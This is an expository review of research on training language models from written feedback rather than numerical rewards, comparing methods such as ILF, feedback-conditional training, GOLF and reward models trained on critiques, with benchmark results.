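*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from rewards, and in some environments is exponentially more efficient. For example, a lock with 20 on-off switches has about a million settings. The feedback "wrong" rules out only one of them, while "switches 3 and 7 are wrong" reveals the correct setting after one try.

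However, the argument is about one score for one response, and a reward function contains much more information than that. Sumers and colleagues turned each comment into values for nine features, which is enough for the robot to choose what to collect next. A reward model for text could similarly give the redundant response 0.8 and a shorter version 0.9. The difference between the scores shows how to improve, but the language model has to find the shorter version by trial and error before it can benefit, whereas a person can ask for that version in a comment.

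### Training on rewrites

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) is an early way to use the comment itself. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote a summary, and an annotator described the summary's most important fault. The model then used the comment to write five new versions. The researchers asked the model whether each version incorporated the feedback and selected the one with the highest probability of "Yes". They then trained GPT-3 to produce the selected version from the post alone, so the finished model needs no comments.

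The comments improved the rewrites, though less than one might expect. Human judges preferred a rewrite to the original summary 59.4% of the time when the model had no comment, 63.9% when it had one, and 69.1% when the selection step also picked the best of five rewrites. Asking for another version without a comment therefore accounts for about half of the total 19.1-point gain over an even split.

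For comparison, Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 human choices between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64. Human judges then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones:

| Method | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Training on human-written summaries | 35.4% |
| ILF | 36.0% |
| Reward model, best of 64 | 45.1% |
| ILF and reward model, best of 64 | 50.8% |

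Combining ILF with the reward model worked better than using either alone, so the comments and the choices seem to have provided different information. The comparison between ILF and the reward model was uneven in both directions, though. The reward model could choose from 64 summaries per post, while ILF generated only one. But annotators needed about 183 seconds to write a comment and 62 to make a choice, so they could have made almost 15,000 choices in the time they spent on 5,000 comments. The extra choices would probably have improved the reward model, since its accuracy had risen from 67.2% to 73.4% between 1,000 and 5,000 choices.

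ILF doesn't avoid scores entirely either, because its selection step assigns one to each rewrite. This score was a fairly weak way to choose, since the selected rewrite beat a random one 56.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% for rewrites selected by the reward model and 65.0% for the longest rewrite.

### Asking for a response that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues train a model to write responses that fit given feedback. In the first stage, the model answers a question and a reviewer comments on the answer. The model then learns to produce that same answer when the comment appears before the question. Bad answers are useful too, because a muddled answer is a correct example of what to write after "unclear and disorganized". When someone uses the finished model, the system puts positive feedback before the question.

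For a question x, a response o and feedback c, the model learns

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

where π₀ is the original model and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the response receives that feedback. This is Bayes' rule, as in the speaker models, with a response in place of the reward function. Suppose the original model writes solution A 80% of the time and solution B 20%, and the reviewer calls A "correct and clear" in 10% of cases and B in 80%. The products are 0.08 and 0.16, so a model asked for a "correct and clear" solution should write B two thirds of the time. Luo and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising a reward, the logarithm of p(c | x, o) for positive feedback, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The method removes the explicit score, but mathematically there is still a reward.

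In the second stage, the model writes new answers conditioned on positive feedback, the reviewer comments on them, and the model trains on the answers paired with those comments. If an answer was conditioned on "clear" but the reviewer found it confusing, the model learns it as an example of a confusing answer.

GPT-5-nano played the reviewer and gave a score along with each comment. The score-based method, GRPO, trained on those scores, which makes this a good test of text against numbers from the same source:

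| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, five benchmarks | General reasoning, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Training on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |

The text-based method matched the best score-based one in each column. If scores had lost much useful information, it should have done clearly better. An advantage may be hard to show on these tasks, though, because correctness matters far more than anything else a reviewer could mention. The result also depended on settings. With the smaller batches in Luo and colleagues' follow-up tests, its maths average was 35.3%, below GRPO's.

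The model learned what the feedback meant. On one maths benchmark it got 68.5% right when asked for a response that would earn praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. But taking feedback about conciseness literally made training unstable. Asking for concise answers produced shorter ones, the reviewer approved, and the next round made them shorter still. Luo and colleagues therefore removed comments about length from the positive feedback they asked for.

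The method trains on text, but to prepare the data, they also used scores to decide which comments counted as positive and checked answers for correctness to choose the first-stage examples.

### Using critiques to find better responses

Huang and colleagues keep the reward and use critiques to find responses worth rewarding. In their method, GOLF (group-level language feedback), the model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a judge gives each one a reward of 0 or 1 and a critique. GOLF puts all the failed responses and their critiques into one new prompt, from which the model writes eight more responses, and the judge scores these too.

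If all eight original responses fail, GRPO has nothing to learn from. GOLF then replaces one failure with a successful rewrite, much as Li and colleagues did with revised assessments. Training makes the model more likely to produce that rewrite when given the original prompt without the critiques. The model also trains on rewriting, so its rewrites should improve.

Huang and colleagues averaged results over five benchmarks of chat and creative writing:

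| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, rewards only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, rewards and critiques | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that doesn't pool failed attempts, did only slightly better than using rewards alone, so access to critiques doesn't guarantee a gain.

GOLF's lead with Llama is probably smaller than the table suggests. It relies heavily on a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 69.7. The unadjusted score was 53.4, yet the adjustment lowered the score of every other Llama model. The paper's text also reports a gain of 12.7% on AlpacaEval, while the adjusted scores in its table differ by 61%. Without this entry, GOLF's lead over rewards alone falls from 10.3 points to 7.0, which is still large.

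GOLF matched the reward-only method's final results in slightly less than half as many training steps, but each step can involve twice as many responses, so the saving in computation is smaller. Removing the critiques lowered chat performance by 18.9%, and removing the other failed attempts lowered it by 12.2%. Reinforcement learning with the rewrites beat imitating them by 37.1% on average, which is evidence against relying on ILF's training step when a reward is available.

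The maths results are less informative about critiques, because the "critique" in those problems only stated the correct answer. On programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, GOLF solved 47.7% and GRPO 44.1%.

A method without a reward model did about as well on the same problems, at 47.5%. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model reread its own answer with the feedback in front of it. For each token, they compare its probability with and without the feedback:

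A = log [π(token | question, feedback) / π(token | question)]

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. If someone asks for the numbers up to n and then adds "Don't include n", the code that included n should become less likely. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, A = −2.2, and training discourages that token while leaving most of the answer alone. A single reward for the whole answer can't locate the mistake. In Hübotter and colleagues' own programming tests, their method reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The method still uses test results to recognise successful attempts, which it shows to the model as examples.

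### Reasons to keep a reward model

The strongest reason to turn feedback into a reward is that comments take people a long time to write. In the second stage of Luo and colleagues' main experiment, each round produced 8,192 responses, each needing a comment. At the speed of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators, people would need about 415 hours to write the comments for one round. A reward model can learn from a limited number of comments and then score as many new responses as training requires.

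*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of a human expert. Opus reviewed plans for AI safety experiments that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written. Another copy of Haiku learned to reproduce Opus's written reviews and scores, then served as the reward model. Opus reviewed new plans at intervals to keep the reward model accurate as Haiku's writing changed.

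This gave the same improvement as training on the expert's own scores, with a tenth as many expert reviews. In a second experiment, on short stories by Qwen3-8B, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to a twentieth of the reviews. Reward models that learned only the expert's scores were much easier for the language model to exploit. The text was useful even though its purpose was to produce a number, and this is good evidence that a developer can avoid much of the information loss while keeping the reward model. The method may still need too many reviews for human experts to write, since training on the expert's own scores took on the order of 100,000.

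A reward model is also a convenient way to combine feedback from people who disagree. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on only 70% of choices. Training on rewrites combines their opinions too, but makes it harder to see how conflicts were resolved or to give one group more weight. A reward model can also rank candidate outputs when the system is in use, which raised ILF's result from 36.0% to 50.8%.

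Developers can test a reward model before training anything with it, for example on choices it has not seen. Ye and Benton found that agreement between the reward model's scores and the expert's was a useful, though imperfect, guide to how well training would go. Text-based methods also allow some checks. Scheurer and colleagues had people check the rewrites ILF selected, and 57.4% of those rewrites addressed the comment's main point.

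### Combinations and missing comparisons

Song and colleagues provide further evidence for using text and rewards together. During training, their model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. One version of the method trains the model to give first answers that resemble its good second answers, and another trains it to predict the critique. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, models trained in these two ways solved 80.2% and 88.0% at the first attempt, compared with 37.3% for a model trained with rewards alone. On a maths benchmark the gain was only 2 to 4 points. Just showing the model critiques during reinforcement learning hardly helped its first answers. Replacing the critiques with "correct" or "incorrect" made the first version perform worse.

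None of these studies compares direct use of the text with a reward model trained on the same critiques. Scheurer and colleagues trained their reward model on choices, while Luo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used a judge's scores in their baselines. These are easier to beat than a reward model that keeps the content of critiques, such as the one Li and colleagues trained with checklists. Ye and Benton trained reward models on written reviews but didn't compare them with ILF or feedback-conditional training.

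There is also little evidence about human comments, since language models or programs wrote the feedback in all of these experiments except Scheurer and colleagues'. The same is true in robotics. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots directly on descriptions of their progress and mistakes, and the robots did better than those trained with several methods that use numerical rewards. But a program assembled those descriptions from templates and measurements such as the distance to an object, so they contained no ambiguous remarks.
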